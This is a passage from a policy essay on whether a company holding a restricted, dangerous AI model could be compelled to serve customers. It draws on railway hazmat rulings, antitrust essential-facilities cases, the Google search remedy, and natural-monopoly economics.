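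Almost everyone else opposed Union Pacific's request, as Watson reported in *Shippers Oppose Petition By Union Pacific Seeking STB Permission to Decline Hazmat*. The Department of Transportation said that only Congress could change a common carrier's duty. The Transportation Security Administration said that granting the request wouldn't improve safety or security, and that improvements should come through government rules. Shippers pointed out that the customer, US Magnesium, had been sending chlorine out of Utah by rail for 30 years. Only CSX, another railway, supported Union Pacific, arguing that such dangerous materials should travel shorter distances when they can.

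The Board ruled that Union Pacific had to quote rates and provide the service, but did not decide what rate would be reasonable (Chemical Facility Security News, *USM v UP Oral Arguments*, 2009). Chemical distributors were relieved. They said that an exception for this shipment would have threatened the entire duty to carry toxic cargo, and that many shippers had no other recourse against a railway with a regional monopoly (Bulk Transporter, *NACD hails ruling affirming railroad's hazmat obligation*, 2009).

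The D.C. Circuit later described the Board's reasons in *Riffin v. Surface Transportation Board* (2013). The Board reasoned that government agencies had comprehensive programmes for the safety and security of hazardous rail cargo, and that letting Union Pacific refuse the chlorine would allow it to substitute its own judgement about safety for theirs.

This reasoning settles who decides and leaves CSX's point about distance largely unanswered. Shipping chlorine 1,900 miles may well be a bad idea when there is a supplier nearby. But the customer had requested the shipment, the cargo met the transport rules, and the railway was not entitled to ask whether the trip was necessary.

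If the same principle applied to AI, Anthropic couldn't have turned down a British bank on the ground that OpenAI's model was nearly as good, or that a weaker model would do. An older exception might help a holder whose service is new. In 1936 the Interstate Commerce Commission excused a railway from carrying silver and gold tableware because it had never carried any and more suitable carriers were available.

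The ruling also shifted the dispute to rates. In January 2010 the Surface Transportation Board found that Union Pacific was charging US Magnesium unreasonably high rates to carry chlorine on two routes to Arizona, and ordered new rates that could save US Magnesium up to $1 million over five years. A federal appeals court upheld the decision that December (FindLaw, *Union Pac. R.R. Co. v. Surface Transp. Bd., No. 10-1019*, 2010). Rates had also been disputed for spent nuclear fuel. In a 1989 case before the D.C. Circuit, government and utility shippers complained about what southern and western railways charged to carry it, while the railways blamed the extra costs. A carrier that can't refuse a cargo can still try to deter shippers with high rates, so a duty to serve needs some control of rates to be effective.

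### Eight hundred feet of track

James Riffin and a partner wanted to run a railway about 800 feet long in New Jersey. They told the Board that they would carry anything except toxic inhalation hazards, because the insurance would cost too much and the track's owner was worried about its own liability. The Board rejected the application. Representing himself, Riffin told the D.C. Circuit that common carriers had always been free to choose what they carried, and that a new one should at least be able to choose before it started.

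In 2013 the D.C. Circuit ruled against Riffin, holding that detailed safety rules for a type of cargo can make a request to carry it presumptively reasonable, for new railways as well as old ones. Riffin argued that 800 feet of track at the end of a line would hardly leave a gap in the national network, but the court was concerned about what would happen if every new railway could define its own duties. Two months later the D.C. Circuit (2013) also agreed that applicants who wanted to exclude toxic cargo couldn't use the Board's streamlined approval procedure.

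The Board did not accept expense as an excuse either, because in its view a railway has to meet its obligations even when doing so causes hardship. A railway can stop serving a line only by abandoning it, discontinuing service or declaring an embargo, which is a temporary halt for a problem such as a damaged bridge.

The spent-fuel and chlorine cases together establish that a safety regulator sets the conditions for dangerous cargo, and a carrier can't add its own ban. The carrier may add a precaution if it proves the precaution is worth the cost.

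The rule has some legal weaknesses. *Riffin* relied on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which American courts accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if that reading was permissible. The Supreme Court abandoned the doctrine in 2024 but didn't reopen earlier decisions that had relied on it. An agency that tried to extend the duty to a new industry would now have to persuade judges that its reading of the statute was the best one, so a statute that spelled out the duty would be safer. Other countries may not share the rule. Gallagher and Tougas (2012), in *Apportioning Potential Liability for the Rail Transportation of Hazardous Commodities*, found some authority that Canadian railways have no duty to carry toxic inhalation hazards at all.

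### Who pays for compelled service

If the law requires a railway to carry chlorine and a tank car bursts in a city, it seems harsh to bankrupt the railway for complying. Toxic inhalation hazards make up about 0.3% of American rail carloads, but according to Gallagher and Tougas, the railways' trade association attributed roughly half of the industry's insurance costs to them in 2007. Union Pacific said it could buy $1.2 billion of liability cover in 2012, while a catastrophic release in a major city might cost tens or hundreds of billions (Chemical Facility Security News, *STB Order on TIH Liability Indemnification*, 2013).

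Railways and shippers mostly agree that each should pay for its own negligence. They disagree about accidents that are somebody else's fault or nobody's. Union Pacific wrote a tariff that required the shipper to indemnify it for any liability it hadn't caused, including liability arising from third parties' negligence or acts of God. The Surface Transportation Board opened a public proceeding on the clause.

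In Gallagher and Tougas's example of how the clause would work, a spill is 10% the shipper's fault, 10% the railway's and 80% the fault of a third party with no money. The shipper would pay 90% of the damages. It would still pay 90% if it were not at fault and the third party were 90% at fault.

Union Pacific defended this by saying that the shipper decides whether to send toxic cargo, how much and how far. If shippers bore the risk, they would pass the cost on to chlorine buyers, some of whom might switch to something safer. The shippers replied that the railway controls the car during the journey and is the only party that can prevent an accident then, and that it might be less careful if someone else paid for accidents. The record supported the shippers, since Union Pacific didn't dispute that railway negligence had played some part in every serious recent release. The shippers also said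 that most toxic materials had few adequate substitutes.

The Board refused to approve the clause in 2013, but on narrow grounds. The clause was vague enough to cover losses unrelated to toxicity, and it made shippers pay for smaller accidents that Union Pacific could insure against. According to Chemical Facility Security News, nothing in the decision ruled out a better-drafted indemnity. The Board also set up an advisory committee to study how much liability a railway could reasonably ask shippers to accept, as reported in FreightWaves' *STB forms toxic by inhalation hazmat committee*.

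The parties were still arguing ten years later, in September 2023, when the American Chemistry Council complained that the big railways were using their market power to shift liability to customers for risks that the railways were best placed to reduce. One railway, CPKC, required toxic-cargo shippers to carry at least $100 million of liability insurance. The Surface Transportation Board replied that month that it had heard the concerns and would keep monitoring the issue.

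The Association of American Railroads, in *Why Do Freight Railroads Transport Hazmat?*, reasonably warns that a catastrophe could bankrupt the railway involved and leave victims without adequate compensation. Congress has passed no law for chlorine comparable to the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which addressed this problem for nuclear accidents by requiring reactor operators to have insurance and limiting the industry's total liability.

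A government that forced an AI company to serve its customers would face the same question of who pays for harm. If a thief steals an approved customer's account and uses it to shut down a hospital, the customer may be blameless, the thief may never be found, and the company could fairly say that it had no choice about supplying the account. Legislators would do well to settle the question before the duty takes effect, because the railways' experience suggests that regulators can otherwise leave it open for decades.

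Insurance conditions can also become a way of refusing service. A chemical company or a bank may be able to afford a $100 million policy, but almost no independent researcher could. Gallagher and Tougas describe operating rules with a similar effect. Some railways required five days' notice for toxic cargo and carried it only in dedicated trains of no more than three cars, at no more than 10 miles an hour. Shippers alleged that the rules were really meant to drive them off the railways. An AI holder under a duty to serve could set equally discouraging terms for security audits or usage limits, so a regulator would have to review the holder's terms as well as its refusals.

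### When the customer is the danger

The main danger in shipping chlorine is an accident in transit, which the shipper, the buyer and the railway all want to avoid. The Association of American Railroads reports in *Common Carrier Obligation* (2023) that more than 99.99% of hazardous rail cargo reaches its destination safely. With a restricted AI model, harm can occur after the service has been delivered properly, when the customer uses it to break into a bank or work on a pathogen.

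The safety rules for freight cover things an inspector can see. The shipper must choose an approved tank car, attach the right warning signs and give the railway accurate documents. According to the Association of American Railroads, unless an inspection from the ground suggests otherwise, the railway may trust that the shipper has done this and must move the car.

The nearest equivalent for AI is an eligibility test, which would have to examine the customer. A person can pass an identity check honestly and decide a month later to cause harm, or have their password stolen. Attackers also look for the weakest point in a safety system, which makes them different from accidents. Even if 99.99% of an AI company's customers were harmless, the remaining 0.01% might include the people who had tried hardest to get access.

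In the freight cases, the duty to carry hazardous cargo depends on the responsible agencies having already issued comprehensive safety rules. Anthropic wrote the conditions of its cyber programme itself. A court that applied the railway rule to a company in that position would have no full set of official rules to defer to. The main safeguard would be the company's own judgement about who is safe to serve, and overriding it would be reckless.

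An AI regulator would also find it harder to keep its rules comprehensive. Casks for spent fuel change little from year to year, but a new AI model may have abilities that nobody considered when the rules were written. Under the test in the 1981 Conrail case, a carrier can justify an extra precaution by showing that the agencies didn't know about it. An AI holder could make a similar argument about almost every new model, often correctly. The regulator would need to let the holder delay releasing a new capability, much as a railway can declare an embargo, but with a deadline so that the delay didn't become a ban.

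One advantage of managed access over a railway is that the holder can monitor how the customer uses the service. Telephone law offers a way to divide up the decision to cut off a customer suspected of misuse. Under the Wire Act of 1961, a federal law against interstate betting by wire, a telephone company must cut off a line after a law-enforcement agency tells it in writing that the customer is using the line for illegal gambling. The customer gets reasonable notice and can ask a court or regulator to restore the service. The company isn't liable for complying.

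That procedure keeps the company's own suspicions out of the decision, which is fair to the customer but slow. Waiting a few more days does little harm in a case of illegal betting, but if a customer appears to be attacking a power grid, even minutes might matter. An AI holder would therefore need the power to suspend the account at once on its own suspicion. Innocent customers would have to be protected afterwards, through a prompt explanation and a quick appeal to somebody outside the company.

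## Legal evidence: essential facilities and refusals on security grounds

Competition law already applies to AI companies, and in some circumstances a court can use it to make a monopolist share what it controls. A firm denied access to a restricted model therefore doesn't have to wait for a legislature to impose a common-carrier duty on the holder. American courts have almost stopped ordering monopolists to share, but European courts have become more willing to do so, and in February 2025 they set out when a security risk excuses a refusal.

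### American law: a bridge, a power line and a ski pass

In the early 1900s, a group of railways controlled the bridges and the ferry that took trains across the Mississippi at St. Louis. In *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association* (1912), the Supreme Court ordered the group to admit any other railway as a joint owner or as a user on just and reasonable terms. A railway that chose ownership got a share in decisions as well as use of the bridges, whereas Anthropic's customers get no share in its decisions. The Court had unusual grounds for going so far because competitors had combined to buy up the crossings, while most later cases concern one company and its own asset.

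Otter Tail Power sold electricity to small towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When some of the towns tried to set up municipal systems, it refused to sell them wholesale power or to carry other suppliers' power over its lines, though no engineering problem prevented it from doing either. In 1973 the Supreme Court ruled against the company, rejecting its argument that providing these services would erode its business.

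Ten years later a federal appeals court in Chicago set out a four-part test. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), the long-distance company MCI needed AT&T's local networks to reach its customers. The court held that a company in MCI's position must show that:

- a monopolist controls the essential facility;
- a competitor can't practically or reasonably duplicate it;
- the monopolist has denied the competitor the use of it; and
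- the monopolist could feasibly provide it.

The outcome of *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands* (1985) depended on motive. One company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and for years it had sold a joint six-day pass with the smaller rival that owned the fourth. It pulled out after a dispute over the revenue, and even rejected the rival's offer to buy its lift passes at full retail price (Hovenkamp 2022, *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech*). Because the company gave up money by refusing that offer, the Supreme Court let the jury infer that it did so to hurt its rival.

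Phillip Areeda, an antitrust scholar at Harvard, complained in *Essential Facilities: An Epithet in Need of Limiting Principles* (1989) that no case gave a consistent rationale for the essential facilities doctrine or weighed the drawbacks of making a company share what it had created. The prospect of forced sharing gives companies less reason to build facilities and gives their rivals less reason to build alternatives. A judge who orders sharing must also set the price and terms and then supervise the parties, as a regulator would. Areeda didn't want courts to order sharing when it would require that much supervision.

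The Supreme Court largely adopted Areeda's view in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). A 1996 law required Verizon to share parts of its local telephone network with rivals, and it had filled their orders badly. The Court held that this didn't violate antitrust law. The ski company in *Aspen* had sold its passes voluntarily, whereas Verizon offered these services only because the 1996 law required it to. Regulators could also already compel access. The Court placed *Aspen* at or near the outer limit of liability and remarked that it had never recognised an essential-facilities doctrine. It also repeated Areeda's warning against a duty that a court "cannot explain or adequately and reasonably supervise".

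Since *Trinko*, most federal appeals courts have demanded so much proof that, according to Hovenkamp, plaintiffs can hardly ever win. He thinks judges have confused two kinds of refusal. Suppose a company has the only satellites that bring fast internet to rural areas. It might refuse to let other internet providers use the satellites, or it might block other companies' internet telephone services so that its subscribers have to buy its own. Hovenkamp would allow the first refusal, because few companies would launch satellites if they had to share them with direct competitors. The second extends a monopoly into another market, and he would judge it as strictly as forcing customers to buy two products together.

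In his view, Anthropic could refuse to let OpenAI build on Mythos, but it might be held liable for denying access to a firm whose flaw-scanning service competes with Anthropic's Claude Security. American courts haven't adopted this distinction.

### European law: newspapers and car screens

Oscar Bronner published *Der Standard*, a small Austrian newspaper, and wanted a larger publisher, Mediaprint, to deliver it through its home-delivery scheme, the only nationwide one in Austria. In *Bronner* (1998), the EU's Court of Justice held that refusing access to such a service is an abuse of a dominant position only if the service is indispensable to the firm requesting it, and the refusal is likely to eliminate all competition from that firm and has no objective justification.

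Bronner could still sell his paper by post and in shops and kiosks, so Mediaprint's home-delivery scheme wasn't indispensable. He also couldn't rely on being too small to build his own, because he had to show that a second scheme would be unprofitable even for a publisher with a circulation like Mediaprint's.

The court has since narrowed the range of cases that must meet this test. In *Google Shopping* (2024), Google had given rival price-comparison sites a place in its search results but displayed its own service more prominently. The law firm Linklaters explains that *Bronner* didn't apply because Google had already granted access and the complaint was about discriminatory terms.

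Android Auto puts a phone's apps on a car's screen. In 2018 the Italian company Enel X asked Google to make Android Auto work with its app for finding and booking electric-car charging points. Google refused, citing security and the work needed to write a new template, the software that lets a type of app run on Android Auto. The Italian competition authority fined Google about €102 million.

In its judgment of February 2025, the Court of Justice held that a refusal like this can be an abuse even if the app could survive without Android Auto, as long as access would make the app more attractive to consumers. *Bronner* protects a facility that a company developed solely for its own business, but Google had built Android Auto for other companies' apps to use. The court held that a company may refuse to write a template if connecting the app would in itself compromise the platform's integrity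 or security, or if some technical obstacle makes the connection impossible. Otherwise the company must write the template within a reasonable time, and it may charge an appropriate fee.

Linklaters, commenting on the earlier opinion of the court's Advocate General, objected that platforms can be open to different degrees. A company that has let in some users may have good reasons to keep out others, and an extra app doesn't always improve a platform. This objection is especially relevant to a restricted model, which is partly open.

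### Applying the tests to Mythos

An access claim over Mythos would probably fail first on the requirement that the facility can't be duplicated, because OpenAI soon had a comparable model. A small security firm couldn't get around this by arguing that it can't afford to train a frontier model, because the test in *Bronner* is whether a competitor of the holder's size could train one. OpenAI's model also makes it doubtful that Anthropic is a monopolist. Even if Anthropic had a longer lead, it might end before the lawsuit did, since more than six years passed between Enel X's request and the judgment in that case.

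If a government licensed one developer and banned all others, duplication would be impossible, and American and European law would treat claims for access differently. Under *Trinko*, an essential-facilities claim is weaker if a regulator has effective power to compel access, whereas in Europe that power helps the claimant. Zapata Sevilla notes in *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets* that, after *Slovak Telekom*, a company that already has a legal duty to give access can't insist that the claimant meet the *Bronner* conditions. An access statute for AI would therefore tend to displace competition law in America and reinforce it in Europe.

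Whether the holder sells the model to anyone also matters a great deal. Anthropic sells Mythos to vetted customers, which distinguishes it from Verizon. But American appeals courts usually want evidence that the holder once dealt voluntarily with the plaintiff itself and gave up profits by stopping. A British bank that never had Mythos couldn't show that. The coding company Windsurf, which lost most of its direct access to Anthropic's models in 2025, could at least point to earlier dealings. The courts' focus on past dealings gives a cautious holder a reason never to start supplying a customer it might later want to drop.

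In Europe, a claimant could argue that Anthropic had opened Mythos to other businesses, as Google did with Android Auto. Anthropic would reply that Google wanted as many apps as possible, while Mythos's release was meant to limit the number of users. The Court of Justice hasn't decided a case like that.

Feasibility is the easiest element for a claimant to prove. Anthropic already serves Mythos from its own systems, and adding a customer requires little engineering beyond an identity check and some computing capacity. Supervising the price, eligibility conditions and quality of service would be harder, and here an American judge would think of Areeda's argument that courts should not impose a duty to deal that they cannot adequately supervise.

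The remaining reason for refusing access is safety. The Android Auto judgment refers to the security of the platform, but a customer could use Mythos to attack a bank while Mythos kept running normally. The wording is open to argument, but a court could read the exception broadly enough to cover harm to outsiders, since it would be strange to accept a threat to a car's screen as a reason for refusal but not a threat to a power grid.

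In an older European case, the nail-gun maker Hilti had tried to stop its customers from using other firms' nails, which it said were dangerous. The EU's lower court pointed out in *Hilti v Commission* (1991) that Britain had product-safety laws and officials to enforce them, and said it wasn't a dominant company's job to drive out products it considered unsafe. The chlorine cases rest on similar reasoning. But an AI company has a better argument than Hilti had, because the EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The company could say that it restricts access in order to comply.

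A court would still have to check that the stated reason was the real one. It could ask whether the holder applies the same conditions to its favoured customers and its own products, and whether a lighter precaution would be enough. A difference in security is unlikely to explain why the British arms of American banks got Mythos before the large British banks. If the US government was the obstacle, however, the British banks' real complaint was against that government.

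In 2024 a federal judge in California ordered Google to open its Android app store to rival stores. He let Google screen them for security, but if a rival challenged a requirement, Google had the burden of proving that the requirement was strictly necessary. The Ninth Circuit upheld the order in 2025, and Google and its opponent, Epic Games, later proposed a settlement that would change it. The same rule for a dangerous AI model would expose weak excuses for refusing access, but it would also make the holder serve a doubtful customer whenever it couldn't prove the danger.

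### The model that never leaves the company

Some AI companies keep their strongest models in-house for a time. Suppose one had a model far better than any other at designing drugs, did not sell it to anyone, and used it to run its own pharmaceutical business.

In the United States, a rival drug company would have almost no case. The holder has no existing customers it could cut off and no retail price at which it could refuse to sell. Hovenkamp compares refusing to share an input with direct rivals to a patent owner's refusal to license, which the law allows in order to encourage investment in inventions. Even his reform might not help, because it would apply only when a company uses one monopoly to shut rivals out of a second market. The holder would argue that it competes only in the drug market.

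Under European law, a company can't defeat an access claim just by never having sold the model. In *Magill* (1995) the Court of Justice upheld an order that made broadcasters license their programme listings to the publisher of a weekly television guide, though they had never wanted to supply them for that purpose. In *IMS Health* (2004) it held that a merely hypothetical market for the input is enough. But because the company built the model for itself, the full *Bronner* test applies, and a rival would have to show that the refusal was likely to eliminate competition. That would be hard to show in drug discovery, where other companies can still use weaker models and ordinary laboratories.

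This creates a bad incentive. A company that offers a dangerous model to a hundred vetted organisations takes on some legal risk each time it refuses another, while one that offers it to nobody takes on very little. Outsiders lose more in the second case because they can't use the model or even learn much about what it can do.

### Google's search data and the "qualified competitor"

American courts still order a monopolist to share when it has broken the law in some other way. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly through exclusive deals that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. His remedy includes an access duty with an eligibility test, which the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) explains.

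Google must give qualified competitors some data from its web index and some data about how people search. It must also syndicate search results and text advertisements, supplying them for competitors to show to their own users. Sharing data is somewhat like releasing a model's weights, because the recipient gets a copy, while syndication is more like managed access.

To qualify, a company must meet data-security standards, agree to regular security and privacy audits, pose no risk to US national security, and show that it plans to invest and compete. Both search engines and AI companies can qualify. The Justice Department and the states that sued Google decide who qualifies, with advice from a committee of technical experts. Google can object but doesn't make the decision, whereas Anthropic chooses its own customers under its cyber programme.

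The parties disagreed about how long a competitor's qualification should last. Google wanted every competitor to requalify each year, and the government called this red tape. Mehta sided with Google because an audit finds abuse only after it has happened, by which time users' private data might have leaked. He expected that established companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI would requalify easily. Annual renewal would suit access to a dangerous AI model for the same reason, although a year is a long gap between checks because someone can steal a password within hours.

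Recipients may not sell or share the data without permission from the committee or the court, and they may use it only for search, search advertising or AI products that answer questions. Mehta refused to limit recipients to serving users in the United States, because a company with one worldwide system might have had to build a second.

The government first asked for syndication at no more than marginal cost. Mehta thought that would discourage new suppliers and instead required terms no worse than Google gives its other customers. This avoids a full rate review because the court can use an existing price. This rule would help much less with a model that had no other customers, or one whose holder overcharged everybody equally.

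Google also wanted the right to insist on "ordinary commercial" terms. DuckDuckGo, a search engine that markets itself on privacy, feared that Google would reject its privacy protections as not "ordinary". Mehta mostly ruled out Google's proposed terms because they could give Google a veto. Railway customers had the same worry about insurance and special trains.

This duty has been slow to produce results. The government sued in 2020, and Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026) reported Google's notice of appeal in January. In May Mehta declined to suspend the sharing orders, because sharing was still months away and nobody could yet say what harm it might do. According to MLex (2026), the Justice Department must give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access, so that Google can ask again for a suspension.

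The D.C. Circuit hadn't scheduled oral argument when the US Department of Justice filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) in October. Both sides had asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). The government is defending the sharing orders and also wants a ban on Google's payments for default placement, which Mehta refused to impose. In *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, Google argues that forced sharing would endanger Americans' privacy and discourage rivals from building their own products.

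The privacy objection has some merit, and Mehta shared the concern. The second objection is weaker in Google's case than it would be for most AI companies, because Google gained part of its advantage through illegal deals. The US Department of Justice relies on the principle that a court should take away the fruits of a violation and resolve doubts about the remedy against the violator. A company that reached a dangerous capability first by doing better research has committed no violation. Mehta's rules are therefore a useful model for a statute, but they aren't evidence that an American judge could impose them on Anthropic today.

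The national-security condition protects the United States, and the American officials who brought the case decide whether an applicant meets it. A British firm would have clearer rules than British banks had for Mythos, but the US government would still have the final say.

### Should the European test be stricter?

Zapata Sevilla accepts that general-purpose models may become concentrated in a few companies and that other firms may come to depend on them. He still wants judges to order access only rarely. His main reason is that the big technology companies compete fiercely to open new markets even when they dominate old ones. Microsoft, for example, backed OpenAI partly to attack Google in search. He also fears that companies would invest less in the next model if every successful one became a shared facility.

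His proposed test departs from *Bronner* by relaxing the indispensability requirement and focusing on the reason for the refusal. He thinks indispensability may be too demanding for digital markets, where no physical or legal barrier stops someone from building an alternative. Following *Aspen*, a court would look for objective signs, such as profits given up to harm a rival, and would find an abuse only if excluding competition was the sole plausible explanation. For a restricted model, the safety reason would be decisive, and a holder with a real fear of misuse would win even if it was also glad to keep competitors out.

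Inge Graef, whom Zapata Sevilla cites as an opponent, would make access easier to obtain when switching costs and network effects protect a dominant company from being replaced. She argues that the law should then at least protect competition among the firms that rely on that company. Philipp Hacker and his co-authors would go further and amend the EU's Digital Markets Act, which imposes standing duties on the largest platforms, to guarantee fair access to general-purpose models. Others say that the big technology companies have already recovered their research costs from their monopolies. Zapata Sevilla answers that this leaves out failures such as Windows Phone.

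The disagreement is largely about how secure the leading companies' positions are. Zapata Sevilla is more convincing on cyber skills, where even open-weight models are only months behind and no company seems to have a secure lead. His argument is weaker for a lasting monopoly, and weakest for a legal one, because a licence that keeps competitors out is already a large reward. For a capability that could help someone make a pathogen, it may even be an advantage if a sharing duty makes it less profitable to develop the capability first.

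His article came out six months before the Android Auto judgment. The judgment relaxed the indispensability requirement for open platforms but did not adopt his strict test of motive. Under it, the holder must justify its refusal, and a plausible innocent motive may not be enough.

### Customers, governments and researchers

All these cases protect competition, but many excluded parties don't compete with anyone. Banks are partly covered, because European and British law also forbid a dominant company to treat similar customers differently in a way that puts some at a competitive disadvantage. This rule fits the complaint about competitive distortions made by Joachim Nagel, the German central banker. But in *MEO* (2018) the Court of Justice observed that a supplier that doesn't compete with its customers normally has no interest in driving one of them out of the market. Anthropic isn't a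 bank, so a British bank would need good evidence that the delay damaged its position against JPMorgan.

A government that wants access to protect its hospitals has not been shut out of a market that a court could reopen. The towns in *Otter Tail* were public bodies and still won, but they wanted to replace the company as the seller of electricity. A ministry could put itself in a similar position by starting a security service to compete with the holder's, but that would be an indirect way to get its own systems checked.

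Researchers are worse placed because someone who wants to test a company's safety claims has no product and often no money, and the company's reluctance to help may have nothing to do with competition. The EU filled a similar gap for social media with a separate law, the Digital Services Act of 2022. It lets vetted researchers obtain data from the largest platforms to study the risks those platforms create, whether or not anyone has abused a dominant position.

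## Economic evidence: natural monopoly, price control and forced access

Governments have been most willing to tolerate a monopoly where one supplier could do the job more cheaply than several. Economists call such an industry a natural monopoly, and it is the textbook reason for allowing one company to have a market and controlling its prices. If advanced AI were a natural monopoly, customers would save money by having a single supplier, whatever they thought about safety. If it isn't, they would give up cheaper or better service for the sake of safety, and an access duty would have to make up for that loss as well.

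### One supplier or several

An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can make everything its customers want at a lower total cost than two or more firms could. Joskow (2007), in *Regulation of Natural Monopoly*, writes the condition as

C(Q) < C(q₁) + C(q₂) + … + C(qₖ)

C is the cost of producing a given quantity, Q is the total quantity customers want, and q₁ to qₖ are the amounts that *k* separate firms would produce if they divided the total. Economists call costs that meet this condition subadditive.

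In the simplest case, a firm pays a fixed cost F to get started and then c for each unit. One firm can supply the market's Q units for F + cQ. Two firms spend 2F + cQ to supply the same amount, so the second F is wasted.

Whether a market is a natural monopoly also depends on its size. In one of Joskow's examples, producing a quantity q costs a firm 1 + q², so each extra unit costs more than the last. One firm can supply the market more cheaply than two only while customers want less than about 1.4 units. A growing market can therefore stop being a natural monopoly even if the technology stays the same.

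AI models look like the simple case, because a company pays for training once and each further answer costs it very little. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, concluded that the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly. They cited economies of scale, and also noted that one company can make models for different uses more cheaply than several companies can, and that talent, data and computing power are scarce. The RAND study *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk, 2024) drew up general criteria for natural monopoly, adapted them to how companies produce AI models, and applied them to the market at the time.

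OpenAI's GPT-4 was far ahead of its rivals in September 2023, but by November 2024 seventeen laboratories had produced better models, according to Abbott and Marar's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* Customers were slower to switch. In December 2025, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, both built on OpenAI's models, together still had about 74% of the chatbot market.

*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, by the legal and philosophical scholars Goldstein and Salib (2026), makes the fullest case for the claim in its title. It argues that the fixed cost of training is small compared with the market it opens up. Training GPT-5 may have cost about $1 billion, while OpenAI spent perhaps $5 billion running its models for users and expected more than $13 billion of revenue in 2025. Several firms can each afford a fixed cost of that size, much as several airlines can afford aircraft.

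Goldstein and Salib also argue that later developers can catch up cheaply. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training V3, a much better model, for just over $5 million. Critics replied that this figure left out the cost of the research behind the method. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure also leaves out research, and that anyone can now copy the method. They cite an estimate that training costs halve every eight months, and ask the reader to imagine a 19th-century railway industry in which the cost of laying track fell as fast, so that the first company's head start would soon have been worth very little.

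A third possible source of monopoly is user data. If having more customers gave a company more data to improve its model, the leader would pull further ahead. Goldstein and Salib think this matters less than it did, because companies now improve models mainly by training them on problems in purpose-built virtual environments.

The argument about market size needs adjusting for a restricted model. Fees from a hundred vetted organisations might never cover $1 billion in training costs, and a company that built a model only for them might well be a natural monopoly. But Fable's ordinary customers help pay to train Mythos, because Fable and Mythos share an underlying model. Any company that can afford to train a leading general-purpose model also gets much of the dangerous capability. The cost of training therefore does little to limit such capabilities to one company.

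The best remaining argument for a lasting monopoly is the "intelligence feedback loop" that Korinek and Vipra (2025) describe in *Concentrating Intelligence*. The laboratory with the best internal model would use it to build the next one faster, so its lead would grow, and in the extreme case it would end up with a large monopoly. They also say that the number of companies a market of a given size can support is shrinking fast, although market growth pushes that number up. Goldstein and Salib's figures for past training costs don't rule out the feedback loop. But if it were already strong, the gap between the leaders and everyone else should be widening.

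### How quickly others catch up

The gap is easiest to measure for open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the best open-weight model as of 3 December 2026 and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score. That open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

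| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months |

The general gap has stayed at three or four months for over a year, which is weak evidence against a strong feedback loop. The cyber gap is longer, and it's unclear which way it is moving. AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months is down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open models released in early and mid-2025, but Epoch AI's later estimate is near the top of AISI's range. The two organisations use different tests, so the difference between their estimates may not mean much.

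These figures probably make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the best cyber skills of any open-weight model when it came out, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

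Raschka also compares open models only with closed ones that the public can use. He notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. For a restricted model, the relevant head start begins on the day the holder first had the capability.

The price of a capability falls as it becomes less scarce. AISI's cyber tests include a simulated attack on a company network. One long attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, which got about as far as Opus 4.5.

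A bank might reasonably wait six months for an open-weight copy of a model that writes marketing letters. Waiting is much riskier for security work, because the bank needs to find the flaws in its own systems before attackers have a tool that finds them too. Access is therefore worth most in the months before others catch up. Rate review is poorly suited to so short a period, because if a commission took a year to approve a price, customers could often replace the model by then.

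### A monopoly that only the law keeps in place

If cost doesn't produce a lasting sole holder, only a law that forbids others to build the capability could do so. The case for such a law rests on harm rather than on savings, and the condition for a natural monopoly can be extended to include it. Let H(1) be the expected yearly harm with one holder and H(k) the expected yearly harm with *k* holders. A single holder is then better for society when

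C(Q) + H(1) < C(q₁) + … + C(qₖ) + H(k)

If each holder has a 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster, as in the earlier illustration, and a disaster costs $10 billion, then having one holder instead of ten avoids roughly $860 million of expected harm a year. If competition among the ten would save customers more than that, the monopoly isn't worth having. If the disaster is a pathogen that costs $1 trillion, the monopoly avoids about $86 billion a year, and it's hard to see how competition could save customers as much. These inputs are invented, but the comparison shows why a monopoly might make sense for biology and not for software flaws.

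A monopoly created for safety is harder to regulate than a natural one. Few companies would lay a second railway beside the first, because it would probably lose money. A second AI developer might be very profitable, so the government would have to keep enforcing a ban on competitors. If training costs halve every eight months, as one estimate has it, a model that cost $10 billion would cost $1.25 billion to match two years later, and the government would have to stop many more potential builders. A ban that applied only in the United States would miss several of the most likely ones, since Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek come from Chinese companies.

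The regulator would also lose its best source of information, the costs of similar companies. Joskow describes how commissions use these to judge whether a monopolist's costs are reasonable, which is possible because each city or region has its own electricity supplier. A sole developer of dangerous models would have no similar company. The formula's C(Q) also assumes that the monopolist is efficient, and one with no rivals might not be.

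### What the holder could charge

American regulators normally set a monopolist's prices in two stages. They first decide how much money the company may collect in total, and then divide that total among its customers. Leaving out taxes, the total is

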